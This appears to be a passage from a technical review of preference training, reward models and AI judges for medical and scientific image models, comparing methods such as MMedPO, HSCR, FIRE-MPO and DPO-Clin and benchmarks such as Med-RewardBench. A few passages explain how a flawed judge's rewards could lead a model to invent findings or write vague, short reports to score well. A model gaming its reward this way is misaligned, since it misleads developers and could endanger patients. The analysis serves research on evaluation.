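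All of these scores depend on GPT-4o's reading of medical text, and benchmarks such as Med-RewardBench exist because AI judges may be unreliable in medicine.

### What the expert reviewers found

Two people with medical training checked 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They classed an error as severe if it could mislead a diagnosis and as minor if it left the clinical meaning largely intact.

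| Training | Captions: severe | Captions: minor | Reports: severe | Reports: minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15.0% |
| SFT | 85.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| Text-Hallu | 50.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% |

Text-Hallu cut the number of captions with severe errors from 33 to 20 out of 40. (The study's introduction gives the starting figure as 90 per cent, but that includes minor errors.) After SFT, 34 had severe errors. The gap between Text-Hallu and SFT is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

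This is the study's best evidence that a medical model can learn something from comparing answers that it doesn't learn from imitation. The two versions of LLaVA-Med differ by only 0.3 points on the short questions, so this evidence is easy to miss. A model that makes severe errors in half its captions is still unfit for clinical use.

The reviewers, a rehabilitation physician and a medical student, compared the model's text with the reference. They agreed closely with each other, but neither was a radiologist or a pathologist.

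They also sorted the errors into four types. The counts below are for LLaVA-Med before training and after Text-Hallu:

| Error type | Example | Captions | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of image | Taking a pathology slide for a clinical photograph | 11 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Wrong side or position | Placing a left-lung lesion in the right lung | 5 → 4 | 3 → 1 |
| Wrong body part | Confusing an arm with a leg | 6 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
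| Location too vague | Writing "right lung" for "right lower lobe" | 0 → 1 | 9 → 22 |

The last row suggests that the reports became safer partly by becoming vaguer, since a report that mentions only the right lung can't name the wrong lobe. But vagueness can't account for the whole improvement, because SFT made the reports just as vague, with 24 errors in that row, and left a much larger number of severe errors.

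### Pairs aimed at these errors

Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 new pairs around the four error types. They searched the reference answers for words such as "CT", "lung" or "right", and had GPT-4o replace one with a plausible wrong alternative while preserving the rest of the answer's content, length and tone. For the methods that compare images, they looked for a real image that differed in the same respect, such as one with the abnormality on the other side.

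| Training of LLaVA-Med | All questions | Kind of image | Side or position | Body part | Precise location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.0% | 56.2% | 30.2% | 43.2% | 14.2% |
| Best of the nine methods in each column | 42.0% | 63.6% | 32.9% | 43.4% | 14.9% |
| Targeted pairs, comparing images | 45.6% | 69.0% | 36.0% | 45.6% | 20.8% |

The version that compared only texts reached 45.5 per cent and the version that compared both reached 45.4, so changing the loss made almost no difference here. Changing the pairs gained 3.6 points over the best existing method.

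Kim and colleagues didn't include a control that used SFT on the correct answers in the new set, so some of the gain may come from picking examples that mention sides and body parts. They also tested the targeted pairs only on questions, not on captions or reports, where the severe errors were.

### How two medical methods produce wrong answers

In *MMedPO*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024) also attribute the problem to the preference pairs. They argue that the usual procedure produces wrong answers that are too easy to reject, such as one that puts a gallstone in the lung. A model can reject that answer from general knowledge without using the image.

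MMedPO first has the medical model answer each question several times. GPT-4o picks the answer that conflicts most with the reference answer, or writes a wrong one itself if none is bad enough. Separately, a tool called MedKLIP marks the part of the image that seems to show disease, and MMedPO covers that part with noise. As in MCM-DPO, training then makes the reference answer more probable with the clean image than with the noisy one.

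Each pair's weight in the loss depends on how clinically meaningful its wrong answer is. Several medical language models exchange assessments of the answer until they agree on a score, so a plausible misdiagnosis influences training more than an impossible finding such as a gallstone in the lung. For noisy images, the weight depends on MedKLIP's confidence score for the region.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *HSCR* that GPT-4o's wrong answers have a different problem: the medical model would seldom give them. Training a model to avoid a mistake it rarely makes is unlikely to change its behaviour much. They had GPT-4o and LLaVA-Med write rejected answers for the same medical images, then measured how probable the resulting pairs were under the medical model. Most values were below 0.5 for GPT-4o and above 0.6 for LLaVA-Med. These are presumably averages per word, since the probability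 of a whole long answer would be far smaller.

HSCR therefore gets the wrong answers from the medical model itself. It removes 70 per cent of the converted image patches before they reach the language model, and checks which words in the answer this affects most. For each possible word, it combines the model's raw score with the full image, $s$, and its score with the reduced image, $s'$:

$$c = (1 + 0.9)\,s - 0.9\,s'$$

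In an invented example for the chest X-ray, "left" scores 3 and "right" scores 2 with the full image. With most of the image gone, "left" drops to 1 and "right" stays at 2. Then $c$ is 4.8 for "left" and 2.0 for "right". The score for "left" depends on the image, but the model would tend to write "right" even with most of the image gone. HSCR puts words with a low $c$, such as "right", into the rejected answer.

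The method produces several wrong answers to each question and ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the reference. The model learns to prefer the reference to all of them, and also to prefer a nearly right answer to a badly wrong one. Jiang and colleagues tested these two kinds of comparison separately. Averaging their six accuracy and recall scores on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA gives:

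| Training of LLaVA-Med | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9 |
| Reference against GPT-4o's wrong answers | 43.3 |
| Reference against the model's own wrong answers | 43.9 |
| The model's own wrong answers against each other | 44.9 |
| Both kinds of comparison with its own wrong answers | 46.9 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage over GPT-4o's pairs to the source of the wrong answers, but their results suggest that ranking those answers by severity matters more. Replacing GPT-4o's wrong answers with the model's own added only about half a point, while teaching the model that some mistakes are worse than others added about three more.

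HSCR used only 2,000 training examples, which is encouraging because medical labels are expensive, but there was no SFT run on the same examples for comparison. The method also worked on photographs. When LLaVA-1.5 was trained on data from RLHF-V, HSCR reduced the share of answers with hallucinations on AMBER from 36.4 to 25.1 per cent, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 34.5 per cent.

### When the model learns style instead of medicine

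A common shortcut in medical preference training is to use the reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. References tend to be short and structured, whereas models explain at length. According to Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, a model trained with DPO on these pairs learns the difference in style. As training went on, the model ranked more pairs correctly and its answers shrank to the length of the references, but its medical accuracy stopped improving.

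In one example, HuatuoGPT-Vision was asked whether the angles between the diaphragm and the ribs were preserved on a chest X-ray. Before DPO, it correctly said yes and explained what that meant, but after DPO it wrongly answered "No".

They also ran DPO on three sets of pairs, which differed only in how they wrote the two answers:

| Pairs used to train HuatuoGPT-Vision | SLAKE, closed questions | SLAKE, open questions | VQA-RAD, closed questions | VQA-RAD, open questions |
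|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% |
| No control of style | 73.6% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 38.9% |
| Both answers in the reference style | 80.8% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Both answers in the model's style | 79.4% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 39.5% |

When the two answers in each preference pair were not matched in style, DPO barely improved performance on open questions, which the model must answer in its own words. Matching the styles helped on SLAKE, whichever style was used. On VQA-RAD, the reference style was clearly better, perhaps because the expected answers there are very short.

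The method that Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues propose, FIRE-MPO, starts from the model's own answer and changes only the medically important words. It then gives a reward only for those words. Let $D$ be the positions where the two answers differ, and let $r_i$ be $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio of the word at position $i$, as in DPO. With $I$ for the image and $I'$ for a copy with noise over the relevant region, the main part of the loss on one pair is

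$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in D} \big[r_i(I, y^+) - r_i(I, y^-)\big]\Big) \;-\; 0.1\,\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in D} \big[r_i(I', y^-) - r_i(I', y^+)\big]\Big)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO restricted to the words that differ. In the chest X-ray example, it raises the probability of "left" and lowers that of "right" without rewarding the rest of the sentence. The second term reverses the preference when noise hides the opacity, to stop the model from answering "left" regardless of the image. This reversal is odd, because a hidden opacity gives no reason to say "right" either. The second term has a small weight and raised the average score only from 69.3 to 69.7.

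Another term keeps the model's word probabilities close to the reference model's. It was essential for reports, where removing it lowered the score on a measure of clinical correctness from 80.7 to 58.4.

To compare the methods' effects on medical words, the researchers had three trained models score the same chest X-ray reports and recorded which one had most increased the probability of those words. FIRE-MPO came first on 59 per cent of the correct reports, MMedPO on 27 per cent and ordinary DPO on 14 per cent. By chance, each would come first on about a third. These figures rank the models against one another and don't measure how much of each model's reward comes from medical words.

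FIRE-MPO raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's average over seven scores from 61.2 to 69.7, while ordinary DPO raised it to 64.5. With Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model, FIRE-MPO raised the average from 63.2 to 67.4, while DPO lowered it slightly. The image encoder stayed frozen, so these gains came from better use of the visual information it already provided. However, all the images were radiological, and training and testing used separate parts of the same datasets.

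### Reports in which only the findings differ

*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole reports. A program extracts every finding from the model's report and the radiologist's, along with whether it is reported as present or absent. Comparing the two lists reveals invented findings, missed findings and findings with the wrong status. GPT-4o then corrects these errors in the model's report but otherwise keeps its wording.

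The list of errors was necessary. When GPT-4o made the corrections without it, training on them made the model worse.

The method, DPO-Clin, also deals neatly with the problem of the hidden opacity. It searches the training data for another image that really does match the model's mistaken report. If report $y_1$ is right for image $I_1$ and report $y_2$ is right for image $I_2$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(I_1;\, y_1 \succ y_2) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(I_2;\, y_2 \succ y_1)$$

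If a model ignores the images and favours $y_1$ by a margin $m$, its loss is $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$. This is smallest at $m = 0$, so a preference for one style of writing can only increase the loss.

Hu and colleagues trained two report-writing models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on both that dataset and IU X-Ray, which they used only for testing. A third experiment used endoscopy images. The scores below are F1 scores for a model called R2GenGPT. F1 combines missed and false findings into one number between 0 and 1. The scores cover 14 abnormalities on the X-rays and a normal-or-abnormal verdict for endoscopy.

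| Training | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.389 | 0.303 | 0.798 |
| SFT, then SIMA | 0.396 | 0.312 | 0.825 |
| SFT, then MMedPO | 0.420 | 0.332 | 0.834 |
| SFT, then DPO-Clin | 0.437 | 0.350 | 0.852 |

SIMA, a method developed for general images, helped only slightly on X-rays and more on endoscopy. The two medical methods did better on all three datasets. This is good evidence that a preference stage can improve results after SFT, but the comparison did not include a model given an equal amount of extra SFT instead.

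### Why studies of MMedPO disagree

Zhu and colleagues report that MMedPO beat the best earlier preference method by 14.2 per cent on questions and 51.7 per cent on reports, both in relative terms. Kim and colleagues found that MMedPO did no better than SFT on questions and made LLaVA-Med's reports less complete than any other method did.

Much of the difference in the report results probably comes from how the reports were graded. Zhu and colleagues used BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which mostly measure how much wording a report shares with the reference, while Kim and colleagues checked individual medical statements. When Hu and colleagues used the radiologists' original reports as the chosen answers, as MMedPO does, the BLEU scores rose slightly but the clinical scores fell. A model can therefore score higher on word overlap by learning to write like a radiologist, without getting better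 at reading X-rays.

The comparisons also test different things. Zhu and colleagues mainly ask whether MMedPO beats other preference methods, and it may well do so. Kim and colleagues ask whether it beats imitation training on the same amount of material. Zhu and colleagues also tested the methods on models that had first been through SFT on the corresponding datasets. Three of the earlier methods they tested, including POVID, were designed for photographs, but the original DPO was the strongest of the earlier methods on medical questions.

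The training material matters too. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-Vision with MMedPO on data from the same collections as the test questions, and its accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions rose by nine points. Kim and colleagues used the same model and method with general medical instructions, and its average accuracy on questions rose by 2.7 points, while SFT raised it by 2.8. The two studies graded answers differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model trained on SLAKE should do better on SLAKE, and without an SFT run on the same data, it is unclear how much of the nine-point gain came from preference training.

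### Clinicians' preferences can also select data for imitation

The preference labels in these methods come from reference texts, automatic edits and AI models, not from doctors' choices between two answers. *Biomedical Visual Instruction Tuning with Clinician Preference Alignment* (Cui, Mao and colleagues) did collect clinicians' choices, but used them to improve the data for SFT.

To build the BioMed-VITAL dataset, Cui and colleagues had three clinicians compare pairs of GPT-4V answers to questions about 300 medical images. The clinicians could pick one answer, accept both or reject both, and they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers put examples of the preferred answers into GPT-4V's instructions when it generated the much larger dataset. They then trained a small model to pick out the best of the new material, using the clinicians'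 choices and GPT-4V's quality scores.

At best, the selection model agreed with clinicians on only 66.7 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers chose that setting from ten by comparing them on the same test data. Trained on the clinicians' choices alone, the model agreed on 55.9 per cent, so 300 images were too few to train it.

Even so, the choices seem to have helped. GPT-4V graded the trained models on 193 open-ended questions:

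| Data used for SFT | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med's data | 57.9 |
| New data without clinicians' preferences | 64.2 |
| Preferences used only in generating the data | 65.7 |
| Preferences used only in selecting the data | 66.3 |
| Preferences used in both | 68.6 |

More than half of the total gain came from newly generated data that did not depend on the clinicians' preferences. The preferences added another 4.5 points, which is useful given how little expert time they took. However, GPT-4V both generated the training data and graded the answers.

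### Neuro-VL had no preference stage

The models in these experiments are small, and most are from 2023 or 2024. One of the newest medical models, Neuro-VL, was trained without preference pairs or reinforcement learning. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it learned from more than 900,000 MRI and CT examinations of the head and neck. The researchers first trained an image encoder to match the scans with radiologists' reports. They then connected it to a language model and trained the whole system on 740,000 questions and answers, adding 230,000 about changes between an earlier and a later scan. At each step after training the encoder, the model learned to reproduce a given text.

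Neuro-VL outperformed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on 16 of 17 groups of questions. Its average lead across all 17 was 15.9 percentage points. An AI judge also preferred Neuro-VL's reports by 2.4 to 1.

It even learned through imitation to resist false suggestions, a problem that developers often address with preference training. Specialists questioned each early version and found that it tended to agree with whatever the user assumed. Zhao and colleagues responded by pairing questions about one patient with another patient's scan, and writing answers that corrected the false assumption. They then tested the finished model on 320 normal scans:

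| Question about a normal scan | Neuro-VL avoids inventing disease | GPT-5.4 avoids inventing disease |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Assumes there is disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Assumes disease in a named place | 97.3% | 51.4% |

Neuro-VL was trained on questions of this kind, so the comparison is somewhat biased in its favour. Zhao and colleagues did not add a preference-training stage, so it is unknown whether one would have improved the model further.

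Neuro-VL differs from the models that Kim and colleagues tested mainly in having an encoder built for brain scans and nearly a hundred times as many training examples as the 10,000 they used. Its language model has eight billion parameters, about as many as LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, so size does not explain the contrast with those models. If a model misreads most of its images, as LLaVA-Med did, better images and reports would probably help more than another way of comparing answers.

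## Can reward models and AI judges rank answers about medical images?

In Med-RewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, doctors and 32 AI judges compared pairs of answers about medical images. The best judge agreed with the doctors in 69 per cent of cases, and the medical models did only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These judges date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer models may well do better. Judging is easier when the judge can compare an answer with a doctor's reference text instead of having to read the image.

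### Where a judge's errors end up

Judges are used in training and evaluation, and they can also help while a model is in use. In best-of-n selection, the model writes several answers and a judge picks one. An error in the judge can therefore do harm at all three stages.

If a judge favours chest X-ray reports that mention a pleural effusion, whether or not there is one, using its scores as rewards would train a model to invent effusions. The same judge would also pick reports with invented effusions in best-of-n selection and grade them highly in evaluation. A developer who used it for all three would see scores rise even as the model invented more effusions.

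*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that judges with higher scores on its benchmark were also better at best-of-n selection. The scores had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy achieved through this selection on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college exam test MMMU. This supports using such benchmarks, at least for exam questions.

A reward or judge that checks only the final answer can also mislead, even if it never marks a wrong answer as right, because it does not check whether the model used the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar and Murali (2026) examined medical models trained with rewards for correct final answers. One model, trained on text alone, answered 63 per cent of VQA-RAD's radiology questions correctly and kept 81 per cent of that accuracy when the images were blank. On PathVQA's pathology questions, it did better with mismatched images than with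 the right ones.

Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't solve it either. Li, Wei and colleagues had each judge compare every pair five times, with the answers in random order, and took the majority verdict, which reduces any bias towards the answer that comes first. But *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stability of a medical model's verdicts is independent of whether the image supports them.

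### Medicine is a small part of the general benchmarks

Three benchmarks are common for general vision-language judges, and none has a separate medical score.

VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs. Most come from existing preference datasets, including VLFeedback, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, and 318 are based on exam and mathematics questions. Li, Wei and colleagues had four small models judge the pairs from the preference datasets, and kept only those that all four got wrong. Graduate students then checked the remaining pairs and removed questions that needed expertise beyond graduate level, so difficult medical questions were among the most likely to be removed.

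Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 pairs of answers for *Multimodal RewardBench*, covering general questions, specialist knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. They paid experts $250 an hour to check the longer answers, with separate experts for each of 30 exam subjects. Medicine is one of those subjects, but the exam questions together make up only 12 per cent of the benchmark.

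Zhang and colleagues sampled the 170 pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench at random from their MM-RLHF dataset. The dataset includes some medical images, but the benchmark is too small to measure performance on them.

### Why one reward model scored both 82 and 50 per cent

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on MM-RLHF. It writes a short critique of an answer and then gives a score. In Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, its results on the three benchmarks look as if they belong to different models:

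| Judge or reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.2% | 67.1% | 82.3% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 66.2% | 66.6% | 71.2% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 73.0% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| VL-MDR, Chen and colleagues' own model | 73.1% | 69.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 70.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% |

VL-RewardBench is unusually hard for small models because of how its pairs were selected, so a score of 50.2 per cent does not mean that the model was guessing. One of the four models used to filter the pairs was a close relative of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues started from. LLaVA-OneVision-7B itself scored 29.6 per cent, so training on MM-RLHF raised the score by about 20 points. When the result first appeared in February 2025, it was higher than that of every open model in the comparison,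 including some ten times as large.

The design of the reward model also matters. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained several types of reward model on the same data. On VL-RewardBench, a model that wrote a critique before scoring averaged 62.8 per cent, while one that scored directly averaged 75.6 per cent.

Overlap between training and test data may explain some of the higher scores. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on RLAIF-V, one of VL-RewardBench's sources, it scored 92.4 per cent on the benchmark's hallucination part. VL-MDR's training data drew on four of the benchmark's seven sources. MM-RLHF-Reward scored 82.3 per cent on a sample from the dataset used to develop it. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends publishing which comparisons a reward model was trained on, alongside tests for its intended use.

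The low score is therefore weak evidence of a difference between kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues argue more directly that reward models trained mostly on conversations and real-world images fail on more varied material. Their example is LLaVA-Critic, which scored 45 per cent on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. But the model it was trained from scored 24 per cent, and LLaVA-Critic did better in every category, including video and multiple-choice questions. Its training seems to have carried over to some extent, though not enough to make it a good judge.

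Some of what these benchmarks measure may have little to do with images. A reward model that Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained only on text pairs averaged 69.8 per cent across the three benchmarks, while one trained on MMPR's image pairs averaged 64.0. *MSRL* (2026) also reports that training a model to judge text makes it better at judging answers about images. Text training could teach a judge to spot contradictions or poor arguments, but not to recognise a collapsed lung.

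### How doctors labelled Med-RewardBench

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *Med-RewardBench* specifically to test medical AI judges. They had five small models answer questions about images from five medical datasets. They kept the questions that fewer than three models answered correctly, then sampled 80 for each of 13 organs or body regions. After clinicians checked these, 1,026 cases remained, including radiology and microscope images.

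Twelve models then answered the questions, and Ding and colleagues picked two answers at random for each. Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience chose the better answer on six criteria:

- accuracy;
- relevance to the question and image;
- comprehensiveness, such as covering other possible diagnoses;
- creativity, which includes noticing subtle signs;
- responsiveness, meaning a clear and well-structured reply;
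- overall quality.

General practitioners can judge whether an answer is useful and clear, but they are not the specialists who would normally read a pathology slide or a retinal scan. The answers were picked at random, so both could be wrong, and the doctors would then have had to choose the less bad one.

In Ding and colleagues' check of 84 uncertain cases, at least two of the three doctors agreed on every verdict, which is guaranteed when three people choose between two answers. They also report that all three doctors agreed on most criteria, which is better evidence, though doctors with similar training can make the same mistake.

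Errors in the labels would limit even a perfect judge. Suppose the doctors' verdict is right with probability $q$ and the judge's with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If $q$ were 0.85, a perfect judge would score 85 per cent, and a judge that scored 69 per cent would be right roughly 77 per cent of the time. This value of $q$ is hypothetical, but the best judges could be somewhat more accurate than their scores.

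### How the 32 judges did

These are the overall verdicts of some of the judges:

| Judge | Type | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | General | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | General | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 65.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 60.3% |
| MedDr | Medical | 57.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | Medical | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 54.8% |
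| Qwen2-VL-7B | General | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | General | 52.1% |
| Med-Flamingo | Medical | 51.3% |

The usefulness of a judge that is right 69 per cent of the time depends on how it is used. Suppose a model writes two independent answers to each question, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Both are right a quarter of the time and both are wrong a quarter of the time, so the judge's choice affects accuracy only in the remaining half. If the judge picks the right answer in those cases with probability $p$, accuracy is $0.25 + 0.5p$. A judge with $p = 0.69$ therefore raises accuracy from 50 to about 60 per cent, one with $p = 0.55$ raises it to 52.5 per cent, and a perfect judge raises it to 75 per cent.

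A judge can make mistakes that take no medical knowledge to spot. In one example, GPT-4o compared two answers to the question of what an angiography image, which shows the blood vessels of the eye, reveals about the condition of the retina. One answer was that there are abnormal vessels. The other said only that the image shows the vessels and that they supply the retina with oxygen and nutrients. GPT-4o preferred the second answer on all six criteria, partly because it wrongly credited that answer with mentioning possible abnormalities.

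Judges could also agree with the doctors on one criterion but not on another. On abdominal images, GLM-4V, a general model, agreed with them about comprehensiveness in 81 per cent of cases but about creativity in only 37 per cent, which is worse than guessing. This looks like criterion shift, but not every general model showed it. InternVL2-40B scored 75 per cent on both criteria.

Safety is not one of the six criteria, although an accurate answer can still be unsafe. *IMCBench* (2026) tested eight models in simulated conversations with patients about clinical images, using a jury of AI judges calibrated against clinicians' ratings. It found that an accurate description of an image did not guarantee safe advice.

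### How much weight the scores can bear

A judge's overall score would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 1,026 cases, and its score for one organ about 5.5 points with 80 cases. But the published percentages suggest there were fewer cases. For example, most scores on heart images are multiples of 2 per cent, as expected with 50 cases but not with 80. The open models' scores are consistent with 50 to 79 cases per organ, or about 760 in all. That raises the standard error to about 1.8 points overall and 7 points for an organ with 50 cases.

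Most differences between organs or departments are therefore too uncertain to interpret. Ding and colleagues suggest that ear, nose and throat medicine poses unique challenges because the judges' scores vary so much. Judging from the percentages, this specialty had about 41 cases, which gives each score a standard error of 7.8 points. If 32 judges guessed independently, their highest and lowest scores would typically be about 32 points apart, compared with the actual gap of 36 points.

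Some of the results also seem to contain mistakes. GPT-4o's scores on the 13 organs average 56.3 per cent, but its overall score is given as 52.1 per cent. On abdominal images, LLaVA-Med and MiniCPM-V2-6, a general model, have identical scores on all six criteria, almost certainly because of a copying error, so LLaVA-Med's result deserves little trust. The scores of MedDr and HuatuoGPT-Vision show no such problem, and both models still score well below the best general models.

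Training a model to answer medical questions may not teach it to compare answers. Results were similar on *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in individual steps of medical reasoning. Five medical models averaged 55.2 out of 100. General reasoning models ranged from 38.7 to 67.2, so general training doesn't guarantee success either.

### Are judges worse at medicine than at other subjects?

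A low medical score doesn't show that judges fail to transfer, because the same judges might do badly everywhere. The table compares their scores on Med-RewardBench and the general benchmarks, using the corrected average for GPT-4o:

| Judge | Med-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5% | 67.2% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 55.3% | 71.5% |
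| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.3% | 51.0% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 65.3% | 39.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.0% | 31.9% | – |

Four of these six judges scored higher on the medical benchmark than on VL-RewardBench, surely because VL-RewardBench uses pairs that small models got wrong. Multimodal RewardBench is a fairer baseline because its pairs weren't selected this way. The three judges with scores on both Multimodal RewardBench and the medical benchmark did 8 to 15 points worse on the medical one.

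This suggests a medical gap, but other differences could account for some of it. In most of Multimodal RewardBench, one answer is right and the other wrong, which makes the choice easier. In one section, however, both answers are right or both are wrong, and annotators chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o scored 69.0 per cent there and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.8 per cent, well above their medical scores. But Yasunaga and colleagues left out pairs on which their annotators couldn't reach a clear majority. To measure the medical gap properly, researchers would need to collect and label medical and everyday pairs in the same way.

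GPT-4o beat Qwen2-VL-72B by 26 points on VL-RewardBench but scored 9 points lower than it on medical images. A developer who chose between them by general score would have picked the worse medical judge.

### Training a medical judge

Ding and colleagues tried to improve Qwen2-VL-7B with 10,000 further medical questions, without any labels from doctors. They trained one version with SFT on answers from Qwen2-VL-72B. They trained the other with DPO, using the 72B model's answers as chosen and a two-billion-parameter model's answers as rejected.

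| Judge | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.2% |
| After DPO | 54.9% |
| After SFT | 57.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, the source of the better answers | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without this training | 65.0% |

Only the improvement from SFT is reasonably secure, though Ding and colleagues call both improvements substantial. If 300 of about 760 verdicts changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the change is about 2.3 points. The 5.3-point gain from SFT would then be 2.3 standard errors, while the 2.7-point gain from DPO would be only 1.2 and could easily be chance.

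Switching to the next version of the same general model gained 12.8 points, more than twice the gain from SFT. This is one reason to expect better results from current models, though we can't tell how much better. The experiment also doesn't show what training on doctors' own verdicts would achieve. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) offers an easier test for newer medical models, detecting clearly wrong answers.

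### Judges with a reference answer

Med-RewardBench gives the judge an image and two answers, but no reference answer. Many medical evaluations make the task easier by providing one. In *ClinFusion* (2026), for example, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This mainly requires understanding medical text, because a doctor has already read the image.

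AI judges can grade written reports on medical images quite well. For *RadJEPA* (2026), two clinicians and three small AI judges graded 500 generated chest X-ray reports. The clinicians agreed almost perfectly with each other (kappa 0.91), and every AI judge had at least substantial agreement with each clinician. The AI judges' majority verdict was within one point of the clinicians' score in 94 per cent of cases. One of the judges, Qwen-3-4B, doesn't accept images, so it must have worked from text. The result supports using such judges to compare reports, but not to decide between two readings of a scan.

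A reference doesn't remove every error. *MedJev* (2026) warns that a judge can still mark a correct finding as wrong when the wording is unexpected. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that judges may favour their own answers, which can distort a comparison of models even when their overall agreement with doctors is high.

Judges may also fail to transfer between medical datasets. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), fine-tuning a judge on radiologists' assessments improved its performance on similar reports, but it transferred poorly to other datasets. Scores requested directly from a general model matched radiologists' judgements better than scores from more elaborate methods.

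Even the judges whose scores followed the radiologists' were unreliable at counting errors, especially when a report left out several findings. This is a serious weakness if the judge supplies rewards, because a model could learn that leaving out three findings lowers the score little more than leaving out one. Writing a short report with few claims would then be a safe way to get a good score.

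## What changes when the images are scientific figures or instrument images?

A program can often check an answer about a chart, because the numbers used to draw it may still be available. Developers can then build preference pairs without asking anyone which answer is better. Training on such pairs has improved a model's answers about charts more than training it to imitate example answers did. Images from microscopes and telescopes seldom allow such checks, and there appears to be no public preference dataset in which scientists compared answers about them.

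### Drawn figures and instrument images

Charts, plots and diagrams follow conventions that their authors chose. To read a value from a plot, a model has to find the right line, match it to the legend and use the axis to turn a position into a number. Typical errors occur in that last step. *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images* (2023) reports that an early OpenAI model gave the wrong range for an axis in several graphs. The model also described one axis as logarithmic because of its labels, although their spacing did not fit a logarithmic scale.

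Later models have made similar mistakes. *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, on two charts of the same rising data. When the vertical axis was inverted, the model answered that the values fell.

Like a photograph, an instrument image records a physical object, but its appearance also depends on how people prepared the sample and set up the instrument. Reading it correctly means separating real features from noise and from artefacts, which are marks that the preparation or the instrument produced. For example, a streak in a telescope image may be a passing satellite. The image format can also be unfamiliar. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) point out in *MicroVQA* that fluorescence microscopes can record more channels than the red, green and blue of an ordinary colour image.

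Spectra have features of both groups. A spectrum looks like a line chart, and finding a peak's position is chart reading, but deciding which chemical bond produced the peak takes knowledge of the sample and the method. One research topic can involve many figure formats. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026) describes a test set of 1,951 figures in 49 categories, taken from 205 papers on depositing and etching atomic layers.

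### The point halfway between 10 and 100

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances multiply the value by equal factors. A point that lies a fraction $t$ of the way from 10 to 100 therefore has the value

$$v_{\log} = 10^{1+t}, \qquad \text{whereas a linear axis would give} \qquad v_{\text{linear}} = 10 + 90t$$

Halfway between the labels 10 and 100 on a logarithmic axis, the correct value is about 31.6, but reading the axis as linear gives 55. The relative error is largest about a third of the way up, where the linear reading gives 39 instead of 21. The two readings agree at the labels, so someone who checks only those points will miss the error.

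Suppose a model gives two answers about a plot of bacteria in a sample:

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| A | "The count rises throughout the experiment. At the third measurement it reaches about 55, midway between the labelled values of 10 and 100." |
| B | "About 31.6." |

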